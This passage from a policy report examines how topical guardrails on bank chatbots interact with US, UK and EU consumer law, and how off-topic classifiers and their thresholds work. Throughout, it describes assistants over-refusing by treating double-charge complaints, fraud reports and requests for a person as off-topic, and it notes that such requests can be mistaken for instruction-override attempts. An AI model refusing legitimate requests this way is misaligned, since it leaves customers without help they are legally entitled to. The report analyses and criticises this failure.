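The closest comparison in automated support is the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2025) against Block, which runs the payment service Cash App. When customers reported errors in the app, Block automatically sent template messages. In one, it asked for details that Regulation E does not require, such as whether the customer had contacted the merchant, and if the customer did not answer, Block never began or never finished the investigation. In others, it said that it could do nothing more and would close the case. Until February 2021, the phone number on the back of the card led to a recording. The bureau treated reports made in the app as valid notices, which supports the view that a chat message can start the Regulation E deadlines. It also found Block's ineffective customer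 support unfair, separately from the missed deadlines. Block agreed to pay a $55 million penalty and between $75 million and $120 million to customers, without admitting or denying the findings. As of June 2026, the docket on the CFPB's *Block, Inc* page showed no termination.

State officials have since imposed similar terms. In July 2026, the California Attorney General's *Consumers Were Left High and Dry* (2026) announced a $45 million settlement between Block and 46 attorneys general. Under the California Attorney General's *[Proposed] Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction*, Block may not require extra information before it starts an investigation. Its customer service must be able to receive complaints and error notices and resolve or escalate them, and Block must offer chat with a person at least 18 hours a day. Block denies wrongdoing.

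### When the assistant declines

Suppose the assistant answers the double-charge message with "I can only help with account questions." If the payment was by debit card, the bank may already have received a valid notice, and the refusal does not cancel it. A customer can withdraw a notice voluntarily, but someone who gives up after a refusal has hardly done so. The bank then reaches June 15 without making a decision or giving a credit. Nobody there knows about the missed deadline, because nobody has opened a case and the evidence is in a transcript that the guardrail has labelled off-topic.

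With a credit card, the bank's duties depend largely on how its billing rights statement allows customers to send notices. If the bank accepts notices in chat, it again faces deadlines that it does not know about. If it accepts them only by post, it probably has no duty yet under Regulation Z, and the customer bears the risk, because they still have to write to the right address within 60 days and the assistant has not told them so. The bank may also face a claim of unfairness, since the CFPB found Goldman's delays unfair whether or not the disputes qualified as billing error notices.

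The bank could argue, as Apple could not, that the customer could reasonably have avoided the harm. Apple's customers had reason to think that their disputes were under way, whereas a customer who gets a flat refusal knows that the chat has failed and can telephone. This argument is fair if the refusal includes a number that a person answers, but much weaker if the customer has nowhere else to go, as Cash App's customers found when they called.

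A safer design would record the dispute before asking for more details and before any topical guardrail can end the conversation. The bank can still restrict what the assistant says about the case. For example, it might require the assistant to save the message with the time of receipt, open a case and give the customer a reference number, but forbid it to predict whether the customer will win.

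## The UK regulator's standards for automated customer support

Britain's conduct regulator, the FCA, judges a firm's support by whether it gives customers a good outcome. This test is broader than the one in the American orders against Apple, Goldman Sachs and Block, which depended heavily on what counts as notice of an error and what the company must then do. The FCA's test comes from the Consumer Duty, a set of rules that took effect in July 2023 and covers support in any channel, including AI assistants, branches and call centres. *Banks*, a written answer to Parliament by the Treasury minister Livermore (2026), confirmed that firms still have these responsibilities when they use AI.

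### What the Consumer Duty requires

Under the Consumer Duty, a firm must act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. It must act in good faith, avoid causing them foreseeable harm, and help them pursue their financial objectives. More detailed rules cover products, price, consumer understanding and consumer support.

The rules on consumer support matter most for topic restriction. A bank's support must meet its customers' needs, including those of vulnerable customers. The bank must also ensure that customers do not face unreasonable barriers when they make an enquiry, switch products, make a claim, complain or leave. Delay, distress and inconvenience can be unreasonable barriers even when there is no fee.

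The word "unreasonable" gives banks some discretion. A card assistant that declines a mortgage question and links to the mortgage team delays the customer by a minute, but if it rejects three versions of the same fraud report before giving a telephone number, the customer may lose money in the meantime. The rule does not prescribe a channel or a maximum number of attempts, so a bank can restrict its assistant tightly as long as customers have another route that works for them. Banks have reason to check that customers have one. The FCA's *Consumer understanding* (2026), a review of how firms communicate, cites a 2024 survey in which three in ten people said a firm had withdrawn their preferred channel, and most of them had difficulty as a result.

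The Duty requires appropriate friction, such as a scam warning before a payment, to slow customers down for their own protection, but a refusal that delays a fraud report doesn't protect anyone.

The rules on consumer understanding require banks to give customers information they can understand, when they need it. These rules also apply to the wording of refusals. If a bank has charged a customer twice, the reply "I can only help with banking questions" is misleading because it implies that the charge is not a banking question. According to the FCA's review, one in seven adults has literacy skills at or below the level expected of a child aged nine to eleven. Banks therefore need refusals in very plain language and guardrails that can handle unclear messages.

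A bank can cause foreseeable harm by failing to act, and whether harm is foreseeable depends on what the bank knew or should have known at the time. It may not foresee the first time a new guardrail blocks a complaint. After a month, however, it has transcripts of such cases and would struggle to justify not having read any of them.

### How little a customer must say to complain

The FCA's Handbook defines a complaint as "any oral or written expression of dissatisfaction, whether justified or not", about a financial service. The complainant must allege that they have suffered, or may suffer, financial loss, material distress or material inconvenience. The complaint must also fall within the remit of the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles customers' disputes with financial firms for free.

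Customers can make a complaint without using the word "complaint", asking for compensation or being right. A daughter can complain on behalf of her father. FCA guidance tells firms to accept complaints made by any reasonable means, which would probably include the chat in a bank's app if the bank sends customers to the app for help. The American credit card rule is less generous, since a clear message can fail to count because it went to the wrong address.

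The message about the double charge is probably a complaint under this definition. The customer alleges a loss, explains why it matters this week, and shows dissatisfaction by remarking on the chief executive's bonus. "Can you check whether this payment went through twice?" is probably just an enquiry. "Your chief executive is overpaid" expresses dissatisfaction, but it alleges no loss and doesn't concern a service to the customer, so an assistant can decline it. "This is the third time I've asked about my refund" is harder to classify. It accuses nobody, but the inconvenience is easy to infer, and a cautious bank would log it as a complaint.

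The bank must acknowledge a complaint promptly, investigate it and normally send a final response within eight weeks. For most complaints about payments, the limit is 15 business days, or 35 in exceptional circumstances. If the double-charge message reached a British bank on Monday, June 1, 2026, the response would normally be due by June 22. The time limit runs from when the bank receives the complaint, however the guardrail classifies it. Banks must also report complaint numbers to the FCA, so a guardrail that turns complaints away makes the bank's record look better.

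### What the ombudsman can do

A customer who gets no answer in time, or rejects the answer, can go to the ombudsman, who decides what is fair and reasonable in the circumstances. The decision binds the bank if the customer accepts it, but it does not bind ombudsmen in later cases.

When a firm has given wrong information, ombudsmen usually ask what the customer would have done with the right information, and do not normally make the firm honour what it said. Suppose an assistant says that a transfer abroad is free, and the bank then charges £20. A customer who would otherwise have used a £5 service could reasonably expect £15 back, while one who would have used the bank anyway might receive only a small payment for the upset. In the Canadian airline case, by contrast, Jake Moffatt recovered the difference between the fare he paid and the one the chatbot had led him to expect.

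Ombudsmen may be unable to uphold a case that concerns only an assistant's failure to log a complaint, because they have often held that complaint handling is not in itself a regulated activity. They can still examine the underlying problem, such as a double charge. Customers cannot sue for a breach of the Consumer Duty alone, so the FCA is best placed to act against a guardrail that blocks large numbers of complaints.

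### The October 2026 publication on AI

On October 19, 2026, the FCA published examples of good practice and areas for improvement in firms' use of AI. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) takes its examples from supervision, contact with firms and the regulator's testing programmes. A summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins in LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026) identifies three areas: the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience.

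Mercer (2026) points out in *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* that the examples introduce no new requirements. A bank's obligations still come from the Duty and the complaint rules, and the examples describe how firms have met or fallen short of those obligations.

Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, gave a speech on the same day. According to City AM's *FCA sounds the alarm on rise of unregulated AI financial advice* (2026), some firms use AI to route customers to a person according to how severe their complaint is. This can put the most urgent cases first, but only if the AI judges severity well. A customer who writes "bit short this week" may be in more trouble than one who writes in capital letters. A low severity score may justify a longer wait for a member of staff, but the bank must still log the complaint.

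Rusu also criticised tools that lack a defined need, exclude vulnerable consumers or have overstated capabilities. The last criticism would apply to an assistant that greets customers with "Ask me anything" and then declines most subjects. The bank can correct this by changing the greeting and listing what the assistant cannot do and where to go instead, without widening the assistant's scope.

Mercer reports that the examples address test results across customer groups. A bank that calculates only an overall rate can miss a serious problem in one group. Suppose customers send an assistant 100,000 complaints in a year, 10,000 of them from people with limited English. If the guardrail blocks 8% of those and 1% of the rest, it blocks 800 complaints from the first group and 900 from the second. The overall rate of 1.7% may look acceptable, but complaints from people with limited English are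 eight times as likely to be blocked.

Firms also remain responsible for AI that they buy from others, and FCA guidance warns them against depending too heavily on suppliers (O'Hanlon, 2026, *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*). With a topical guardrail, the danger is that the bank accepts the vendor's accuracy figure without testing the product on its own customers' complaints. Outages are also a risk. If the button for reaching staff is part of the assistant, a failure at the supplier can disable both, so the bank should also display its telephone number somewhere that does not depend on the supplier.

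Examples without legal force can still influence supervision. Latham & Watkins expected closer scrutiny and advised firms to compare each use of AI with the examples and keep evidence of how they meet the FCA's expectations. In November, the FCA added *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out expectations for firms, technology providers and social media platforms that develop or deploy AI agents. O'Hanlon highlights the FCA's warning that firms must communicate transparently (*FCA emphasises 'consumer transparency' in AI expectations*, 2026).

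### Testing and monitoring

*Consumer understanding*, the FCA's review from March 2026, has more detail on how firms check their communications. It draws partly on a September 2025 survey of 38 firms, including banks, insurers and payment companies. It mentions chatbots only briefly, as a tool some firms use to answer questions or guide customers through a process, but its findings on testing apply to them too. Like the October publication, it creates no new requirements.

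One firm tested all its new product communications with vulnerable customers and redrafted the text until they reached at least 80% correct recall of the key points. Staff also read live chat transcripts every week to find unclear wording and signs of vulnerability. A bank could test its assistant's refusals the same way, by showing them to customers and asking where they would report a double charge.

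The FCA criticised firms that collected chat logs or drop-off figures (the number of customers who abandon a process) but could not explain what they had learned from them. Several firms also treated a lack of complaints as evidence that customers understood what the firms told them. This second mistake is especially dangerous with topic restriction, because a guardrail that blocks complaints lowers the complaint count and so makes the bank's results look better. The bank has to look for the missing complaints in the conversations that the guardrail ended, for instance by having staff read a random sample each week and count the messages that meet the FCA's definition of a complaint.

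### Whether chat services notice vulnerable customers

In another review, on how firms monitor customer outcomes, the FCA described a firm that added AI keyword recognition to its in-app chat. The software picked out possible signs of vulnerability and sent customers to the right support team, which greatly reduced response times. In *What connects broccoli, AI and good practice?*, written for the charity Money and Mental Health, Stevens (2026) suspects that the "AI" was an older technique, such as rules or keyword matching, that contact centres have used for more than a decade.

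Stevens also describes a test by the charity's mystery shopper, a person who poses as a customer. The shopper told a bank's chatbot that they were struggling with a mental health problem, which was affecting their spending. Within about a minute, the chatbot recognised the disclosure and passed the conversation to a member of staff, who explained that a specialist team could help. The shopper was not comfortable using the telephone, so the staff member transferred the chat directly to the specialists, and the shopper did not have to repeat their story. The specialists discussed the immediate financial risk, tools on the account for managing spending, and sources of mental health support.

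This shows that a bank's chat service can handle such a disclosure well, but Stevens gives no success rate across banks. She calls the conversation one of the best examples of support she has seen in the charity's accessibility programme, and the charity had worked with the bank for years. The FCA's review also included a less successful case, in which a firm had changed its live chat but advisers still passed customers between them and did not always resolve complex problems the first time.

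The mystery shop is a useful test case for topic restriction because it concerned mental health. A bank has good reason to stop its assistant from giving medical advice, but a crude guardrail might block any mention of mental illness as off-topic. The assistant would then have refused to help the shopper when the bank most needed to respond. A better rule would forbid the assistant to diagnose or recommend treatment but let it recognise the disclosure and bring in a member of staff.

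### The UK webchat study

The most widely comparable British figures come from a study by the research company ESA Retail for the Lending Standards Board (LSB), which oversees voluntary standards for lenders. Credit Connect's *Financial services providers' webchats are inconsistent in meeting customer needs* (May 29, 2025) reported the results. In the study, 190 mystery shoppers assessed the webchat services of ten providers, ranging from large high street banks to online lenders. Some services used chatbots and others connected shoppers to staff.

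Of the shoppers who used an AI-driven chatbot, 59% found it unhelpful or very unhelpful, so at most 41% can have found it helpful. Of those who spoke to a live agent, 77% found the conversation helpful or very helpful, which is at least 36 percentage points higher.

Other questions allow a direct comparison:

| Shoppers who felt that the service... | Chatbot | Live agent |
|---|---:|---:|
| understood their circumstances | 35% | 74% |
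| addressed signs of vulnerability | 31% | 50% |
| picked up signs of financial difficulty | 57% | 73% |

Staff did better on all three, but half of the live chat users still did not feel that the agent had addressed signs of vulnerability. Transferring a customer to a person therefore does not guarantee that anyone will deal with the problem.

Credit Connect does not give the number of shoppers in each group. With 95 in each, random variation could move each percentage by up to about ten points either way, which is not enough to explain the gap in helpfulness. A more serious concern is that the two groups may not have had similar problems. If staff handled the harder cases, their real advantage is larger than it appears. The comparison could also favour staff, because it counts people who failed to get past a chatbot only in the chatbot's results. Providers that pay for live chat may also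 have better support in general.

Financial Reporter's *Financial services leaders admit AI strategies risk harming vulnerable customers* describes a survey in which 15% of vulnerable customers said they could not reach a human at all, and another 35% said they reached one only after significant effort. The 77% figure in the LSB study does not cover customers who have this difficulty.

The study is also a poor guide to current language models. Anna Roughley, the LSB's deputy chief executive, said chatbot users were often frustrated because they could not explain their problem freely, and she called generative AI an opportunity to improve this. Many of the chatbots in the study were therefore probably menu-driven or templated. The conversation followed a template throughout in 74% of the experiences that shoppers rated poor, while 89% of the excellent ones involved free-flowing dialogue.

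A language model does away with the template, but a strict topic restriction can frustrate customers in the same way and recreate the loops described in the American complaints. Roughley recommended that providers make clear at the start what a chatbot can and cannot do, and show customers where else to get help. Her advice applies at least as well to a modern assistant with a narrow scope as to the programs the shoppers used.

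### Judging outcomes or giving instructions

The FCA has repeatedly declined to write separate rules for AI. BCLP's *AI Regulation in Financial Services* recounts that, in evidence to Parliament's Treasury Committee, the FCA defended a technology-neutral approach that relies on existing rules such as the Consumer Duty. In *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*, the FCA's chief executive, Rathi (2026), argued that AI develops faster than traditional regulation. Firms can try new products under the FCA's supervision in its AI Live Testing programme. PwC's *Scaling customer-facing AI* lists complaints handling and debt resolution among the uses in that programme in December 2025.

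In early 2026, MPs on the Treasury Committee recommended that the FCA publish comprehensive, practical guidance by the end of the year, according to Latham & Watkins. Firms had welcomed the absence of special AI rules but found it hard to tell how the existing rules applied in new situations. According to the law firm Freshfields' summary of 67 responses to the FCA's plans for live testing, respondents hoped the programme would reduce the regulatory uncertainty that often stalls AI projects. TheCityUK, which represents financial firms, told the FCA's Mills Review of AI in retail finance that some of its members wanted illustrative examples, while others wanted clarification only where there was evidence of a problem.

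The case for judging topic restriction by its outcomes is strong where the failure is obvious. A detailed rule might require a guardrail to classify 98% of test messages correctly, and a bank could meet it even if the other 2% included most of its fraud reports. Under the Duty, the bank would still be responsible for those customers. It would also be responsible if it moved the same failure from the guardrail to a second form, as Apple's designers did, because the customer would face an equivalent barrier.

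The objection is stronger for decisions that a bank must make before launch. For example, the bank must decide whether the assistant may respond to a possible complaint by asking "Do you want to complain?" and treat silence as a no. It must also decide how many blocked complaints in 10,000 are tolerable if staff find and reopen them the next day. Honest compliance officers could disagree on either question, and learning the FCA's view through an investigation is expensive. A contributor to Retail Banker International added that outcomes become harder to demonstrate as AI makes more decisions, and called on the FCA to help firms meet the Duty.

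The October publication partly meets the MPs' request by giving firms examples to compare themselves with. But a bank that reads about another firm routing complaints by severity does not learn which complaints can safely wait. The FCA could provide this guidance without writing new rules. It could publish a few dozen realistic chat messages, including ambiguous ones, and explain which it would expect a bank to log as complaints, which to pass to staff at once and which an assistant may decline.

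## Rights to reach a person in California and the European Union

A new Californian law limits how long customers may wait to reach a member of staff, which the UK's Consumer Duty does not. Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1609, the Right to Human Customer Service Act, on September 28, 2026. From January 1, 2027, when a customer asks for a person, large companies must try to connect them within 15 minutes or else offer an appointment within one business day. The law targets the loops that the CFPB described in 2023 and long waits on the telephone. The European Union also gives consumers rights to human intervention, but only at particular moments, such as before they sign a contract online.

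### What AB 1609 requires

The final text, in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), covers businesses with more than $500 million in gross annual revenue nationally. During regular business hours, these businesses must offer "a simple customer service feature" that lets customers ask for a person. The feature must be available on every platform the business uses for customer service, including online chat and the telephone. Regular business hours are ten hours a day, five days a week, or eight hours a day, seven days a week.

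Once a customer has asked through that feature, the business must make a good-faith effort to do one of two things:

- connect the customer to a member of staff within 15 minutes, or
- give the customer a specific appointment within one business day.

Once the customer is connected, the business must try not to keep them waiting for more than 15 minutes at a time or an hour in total. The 15-minute target does not apply to requests by email, web form or voicemail. A business with a customer telephone line must display the number clearly on its website.

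The business chooses between the two options, and the law does not require it to prioritize urgent problems. A customer who notices an unauthorized payment at four o'clock on Friday could get an appointment for Monday afternoon, when the account may already be empty. A bank therefore needs its own rule for sending fraud reports to staff immediately.

The law requires much less than escalation. A human must answer, but that person need not have a record of the conversation or the authority to fix the problem. A bank could comply by connecting customers to someone who asks them to explain the problem again and then tells them to write a letter.

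### Asking for a person in ordinary words

The most important provision for topic restriction lets a business meet the duty to offer a simple feature by allowing customers to ask for staff "through commonly understood commands, prompts, menu selections, or verbal requests".

If a bank's chat has no button for reaching staff, customers have to type their request, in words such as "agent", "real person please" or "can I talk to someone". None of these mentions banking, so a guardrail designed to recognise banking subjects may label them off-topic, and the assistant will reply that it can help only with accounts, cards and payments. "Forget the bot, give me a human" may be even more likely to be refused, because it resembles an attempt to override the assistant's instructions. In each case the customer has used a commonly understood command and still has no way to request a person, so the bank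 has not provided the feature and would be in breach.

The answer is less clear if the chat also has a button marked "Talk to a person". The law lists the methods with "or" between them, so a working button may be enough even if the guardrail rejects the same request made in words. The 15 minutes start only when the customer asks through the feature, and a bank could argue that the button is its feature. The bill's history helps the bank, because the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026) records that the June version required a "simple, clear, and conspicuous" feature and that the final text kept only "simple". A prosecutor could still argue that a button is not simple if it sits three menus down or disappears when the guardrail ends the conversation.

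A bank would be unwise to depend on the narrow reading, because it can easily check every message for a request for staff before the topical guardrail runs, and keep the button visible as well. The check should cover languages other than English. The law does not specify who must commonly understand a command, but "quiero hablar con una persona" surely qualifies in California.

According to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026), the suppliers Salesforce, Zendesk and Genesys are already building the transfer to staff into their AI products, and Zendesk no longer charges for conversations that a human finishes. If a bank puts its own guardrail in front of such a product, the guardrail could still block the message that should start the transfer.

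### Penalties and proof

The law treats a blocked request for a person more strictly than a long queue. The good-faith standard applies to waiting times, and a business meets it by using "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" designed to achieve compliance. The duty to offer the feature has no such qualification. The law excuses failures caused by emergencies, technical outages or unforeseen circumstances beyond the business's reasonable control. A guardrail that rejects requests for staff every day is hard to fit into these exceptions, since the bank chose it and can read the transcripts.

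The penalty is up to $5,000 for an initial violation and up to $10,000 for each later one. The law does not say how to count violations. A guardrail that blocked 1,000 customers could cost a bank up to $9,995,000 if each blocked customer is a separate violation, but no more than $5,000 if the faulty guardrail is a single violation.

Only public prosecutors can enforce AB 1609 directly, and it expressly creates no private right of action. Customers may still be able to sue under California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows people who have lost money to sue over business practices that break another law. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), the California Supreme Court allowed such a claim based on a federal banking statute, even though Congress had removed customers' right to sue under that statute. No court has decided whether AB 1609 can support a similar claim.

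Proving a violation may be the larger problem. Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, commented on the March draft in *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026). It pointed out that businesses would not have to log or report their response times, so the attorney general would have to rely on consumers' complaints. This is still true of the final law, which also dropped the draft's requirement for a process to handle complaints from people who could not reach staff. A customer who receives a refusal cannot tell whether it was an isolated error, so a prosecutor who suspects that a guardrail caused it will need the bank's transcripts.

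### How far the law reaches banks

AB 1609 exempts hospitals, consumer reporting agencies and some regulated utility services but names no exemption for banks, which suggests that legislators left banks out deliberately. *Customer service chatbots* (2026), from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists two banking problems, disputed transactions and debts, among the matters for which an endless automated loop is especially harmful. The California Bankers Association opposed the bill, which suggests that banks expected it to apply to them.

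AB 1609 exempts consumer reporting agencies, so it would not have helped the mortgage applicant in the CFPB's review who could not get an explanation from a credit reporting company.

Four questions about banks are unsettled.

**Size.** The law does not define gross annual revenue, and a bank's revenue is much higher if the interest it pays depositors is not subtracted. Without subtracting that interest, a bank that earns 5% of its assets each year in interest and fees would reach $500 million in revenue with $10 billion in assets. Most community banks are far smaller.

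The duty covers help with "goods or services", and the law defines services as those the customer has paid for or will pay for. It excludes services that offer a free option alongside a paid upgrade, so a free current account with a paid premium version might be excluded. But a customer who has paid an overdraft fee or card interest has paid for something. Read literally, the law could give one customer a right to reach a person and deny it to another with the same account. A bank would find it difficult to sort customers this way during a chat, and would probably do better to offer the feature to everyone.

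It is unclear whether the California law covers people without an account. The law defines a customer as a natural person living in California and determines residence by the address on the account, but it also refers to service for "prospective" customers, who may not have one. It is equally unclear whether the law covers someone who disputes a debt with a bank they have never used, like the person in the CFPB's review who could not log in because they had no account.

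National banks operate under a federal charter, and federal law preempts a state law that prevents or significantly interferes with the exercise of their powers. In *Cantero v. Bank of America* (2024), the US Supreme Court told lower courts to decide such cases by comparing the state law with those in its earlier decisions. A bank could argue that AB 1609 dictates how it staffs customer service. California could reply that the same rule applies to airlines and retailers, does not change account terms, and allows an appointment instead of an immediate answer. California's argument looks stronger, but a court would want evidence of the actual burden. If the law survives, prosecutors can enforce it against national banks in court, because *Cuomo v. Clearing House Association* (2009) allowed states to bring such cases. State-chartered banks cannot claim a national bank's protection from state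 law.

No regulator has a specific mandate to settle these questions. An earlier draft would have allowed the attorney general to adopt regulations, but the final text does not.

### The fight over the bill

Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur's bill began with much tighter limits. The March draft, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026), gave businesses five minutes to connect a customer to staff, from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. every day. It limited hold time to five minutes at a stretch and ten minutes in total, and required online businesses to offer telephone support.

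In April, a coalition of business groups criticised these limits in the California Chamber of Commerce's *AB 1609 (Zbur) Customer Service Chatbots* (2026). They expected companies to need hundreds more call-centre workers and to pass the cost on to customers. They also warned that staff would rush. Their best example was a caller who claims to be the executor of a dead customer's estate and wants to transfer a pension. Staff have to verify the death and the caller's identity and legal authority, and rushing these checks would help fraudsters.

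Other opponents focused on fluctuating demand. The California Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *Customer Service Chatbots* (2026) quotes the California Manufacturers & Technology Association, which argued that a five-minute limit would force companies to staff for peak demand at all times. The Reason Foundation added that companies use chatbots largely because demand fluctuates. It proposed judging companies by whether they resolve customers' problems, whether through a person or software.

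Zbur told the news site SFGATE, in a story GovTech republished as *California Lawmakers Consider 15-Minute Mandate for Reaching a Live Agent*, that lobbyists had at one point asked for a limit of up to an hour. He chose 15 minutes so that people could finish a call during their lunch break. He also described calling a credit card company whose chatbot "didn't understand" what he wanted. The sponsor, a district of the Communications Workers of America, argued that automated tools handle complicated problems poorly and that the law would also protect jobs. In *Zbur Bill Guaranteeing Access to Human Customer Service Passes Assembly* (2026), a statement from the Office of Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur, the district's vice president, Frank Arce, said that human support was more efficient and better for privacy. The union represents customer service workers, so it had as direct an interest in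 the outcome as the companies did.

The amendments addressed much of the criticism. Under the final law, the time limits apply to waiting, so staff can talk to the supposed executor for as long as they need. Time on hold while staff check documents does count, but a total limit of an hour is much easier to meet than one of ten minutes. The appointment option, which Zbur accepted in the summer, lets a company move requests from a busy afternoon to the next morning. It also lets a bank handle fraud reports before routine questions, which partly addresses a later complaint that the time limits would interfere with triage.

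The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis cites a company's survey of 594 consumers, in which 81% preferred waiting at least a minute for a person to dealing with an AI assistant immediately. But only about 23% of all respondents were willing to wait more than five minutes. If those answers reflect what people really do, many customers will give up before the 15 minutes are over, even when the bank complies.

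The Reason Foundation's alternative has an advantage, since a quick connection to someone who can't help is little use. However, a bank would probably measure resolution with its own data and might count a customer who gave up as a problem solved, whereas customers can check a 15-minute limit themselves. The legislature passed the final version by 58 votes to 18 in the Assembly and 29 to 9 in the Senate.

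### Two European rights

Two EU directives, which member states implement through their own laws, give consumers a right to human intervention in limited circumstances. EU law contains no general right to reach a person at a bank.

Since June 19, 2026, Directive 2023/2673 has applied to financial contracts that consumers conclude at a distance, such as a savings account opened in an app. Before the customer signs, the bank must explain the product well enough for the customer to judge whether it suits their needs and finances. If the bank uses online tools such as chatbots, the customer can "request and obtain human intervention" at this stage. After the contract begins, the right applies only "in justified cases", a phrase the article does not define. The person who responds must use the same language as the bank's pre-contractual information. The directive sets no maximum wait in minutes,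 but "obtain" is a firmer word than California's "good faith effort".

The directive also limits these rules to the initial agreement when a contract consists of an initial agreement followed by a series of operations. Opening a bank account is the initial agreement, and the payments that follow are operations.

The Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225) has applied since November 20, 2026. It covers most consumer loans up to €100,000, including overdrafts and credit cards, but not mortgages. When a lender uses automated processing of personal data to assess whether a customer can repay, the customer has a right to human intervention. They can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, give their own point of view, and request a review of the assessment and the lending decision. If the lender rejects the application, it must tell the customer about the automated processing and how to contest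 the result.

A topical guardrail can easily block this second right. A bank has good reason to forbid its assistant to explain credit decisions, since the model may invent an explanation. The assistant would then refuse to answer an applicant who asks "Why did your computer turn me down?", although the question is close to the request that the directive protects. The assistant can leave the explanation to staff, but it should recognise the request and pass it on.

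### Everyday questions

Most of what customers ask a bank falls outside both European rights. The table shows how the laws would probably apply if a customer raised each problem in chat and asked for a person. The California entries are for a resident who writes to a large bank during business hours.

| Customer's problem | AB 1609 | Distance contracts directive | Consumer Credit Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
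| Wants a savings account explained before opening it | Unclear if they have no account yet | Yes | No |
| An automated credit check led to a refused loan | Probably | Probably not, because credit law has its own rules on explanations | Yes |
| A shop took a debit card payment twice | Yes, if the account counts as a paid service | Probably not | No |
| A replacement card has not arrived | Yes, if the account counts as a paid service | Probably not | No |

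The customer with the double charge and no money until Friday would therefore have a better claim to reach a person in California than in the European Union. European payment law requires banks to refund unauthorised payments and normally to answer complaints about payments within 15 business days, but it does not currently entitle the customer to deal with a person. In November 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed on a payment services regulation that would require payment providers to offer human support as well as chatbots.

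### The EU AI Act

The AI Act does little to help customers reach staff. Since August 2, 2026, it has required providers of AI systems that talk to people to design them so that users know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. A bank that launches an assistant under its own name will often count as the provider. AB 1609 similarly forbids large businesses to present a chatbot as human and requires a clear notice if a reasonable person is likely to be misled.

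The Act's heavier duties, such as risk management and human oversight, apply to systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that assess people's creditworthiness, but not an assistant that only answers questions about cards and payments. If a bank also lets its assistant assess loan applicants, the assistant could move into the high-risk class. The 2026 amendments postponed the duties for credit assessment systems to December 2, 2027, and left the notice requirement for chatbots in place.

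## Off-topic classifiers: how they work and how often they err

Many topical guardrails rely on a classifier, a program that sorts messages into categories, in this case on-topic and off-topic. Under AB 1609, a large bank could break Californian law because its guardrail wrongly classifies "get me a human" as off-topic. Developers report low error rates for some of these classifiers, but mostly on messages that a language model wrote. Even a low error rate can cause a guardrail to block many legitimate messages, because nearly everyone who writes to a bank's assistant is writing about banking.

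### How a classifier judges a message

An off-topic classifier reads the customer's message and a description of the assistant's scope, then scores how likely the message is to fall outside that scope. If the score reaches a threshold, the guardrail stops the message and the customer gets a refusal. A bank can change the scope by editing the description, without training a new classifier.

*A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* (Chua, Chan and Khoo, 2024) describes a way to build an off-topic classifier before an assistant has any users. Developers usually train classifiers on real messages, which do not exist before launch. The team, at Singapore's Government Technology Agency, first described in words what counted as off-topic, including awkward cases such as very short messages. They then had GPT-4o write instructions for many different assistants, with on-topic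 and off-topic messages for each. This produced more than two million pairs of instructions and messages, about half of them off-topic. The team trained two small classifiers on a sample of these pairs.

One classifier turns the message and the scope description into separate lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and learns which combinations indicate an off-topic message. The other processes both texts as a single sequence, so it can relate individual words in the message to words in the scope description. Each classifier took about 0.03 seconds per message on a modest graphics processor, which is fast enough for live chat.

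Current products can work without this training. OpenAI's Guardrails software library includes an off-topic check that uses a general language model. According to OpenAI's *Off Topic Prompts*, the developer chooses the model and describes the business scope. The model then classifies the message as on-topic or off-topic and gives a confidence score between 0 and 1.

The classifier's result depends heavily on how well the developer describes the allowed topics. OpenAI's example is an online shop whose topics "include order status, returns, shipping, and product questions", with no mention of complaints or requests for staff. A capable model may infer that the shop would want to hear about a rude delivery driver. A bank that writes only "accounts, cards and payments" relies on the model to make the same kind of inference.

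By default, the guardrail returns a verdict and a confidence score without an explanation. Developers can turn explanations on, but OpenAI advises them to keep this option off in live use to save money. If developers follow this advice, staff who later review the blocked messages won't see why the guardrail stopped a complaint.

NVIDIA's guardrail toolkit supports a method closer to that of the older chatbots. This method matches each message to the most similar known intent, and the developer can set how similar the two must be.

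### What the threshold does

OpenAI's check blocks a message if the model classifies it as off-topic with a confidence at or above a threshold, which is 0.7 in the documentation's examples. Suppose the model classifies the message about the double charge and the chief executive's bonus as off-topic with a confidence of 0.8. The check blocks it at a threshold of 0.7 but not at 0.9. Raising the threshold therefore reduces false blocks but lets more off-topic requests through.

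The confidence score is the model's own estimate, so a score of 0.7 need not mean the model is right 70% of the time. An earlier version of the documentation for OpenAI's related check for jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its rules) warned that smaller models give noisier confidence estimates and may need higher thresholds. *Adding multi-turn support to all LLM based guardrails*, a change to the library's code, deleted the lines containing this warning. A bank that switches to a cheaper judge should therefore choose its threshold again.

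Software can choose the threshold automatically, but only if the test data have the right labels. *Building Governed AI Agents* (2026), a guide OpenAI produced with the technology firm Altimetrik, uses such a program to tune a private equity firm's assistant. The 16 test messages had labels for jailbreaks but none for off-topic requests. The program therefore calculated that the off-topic check was catching nothing, and lowered its threshold five times, from 0.95 to 0.70. The test data gave no evidence that the check had missed any off-topic requests, but the program saved the new threshold anyway. The guide deliberately started with a high threshold to give the program something to correct. A bank that made the same mistake with its live guardrail would block more customers without knowing why.

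### How earlier messages change the verdict

A customer who has just described a double charge may next write, "Yes, the second one, on Tuesday," which is recognizable as part of a banking dispute only when read with the previous message. OpenAI's check therefore uses up to ten turns of the conversation by default, though developers can limit it to the current message.

Reading the conversation history can also hurt the customer. A question about a missing refund may seem less on-topic after three turns about football than at the start of a conversation. OpenAI's documentation does not give error rates with and without the history, so a bank would have to measure the effect on its own conversations.

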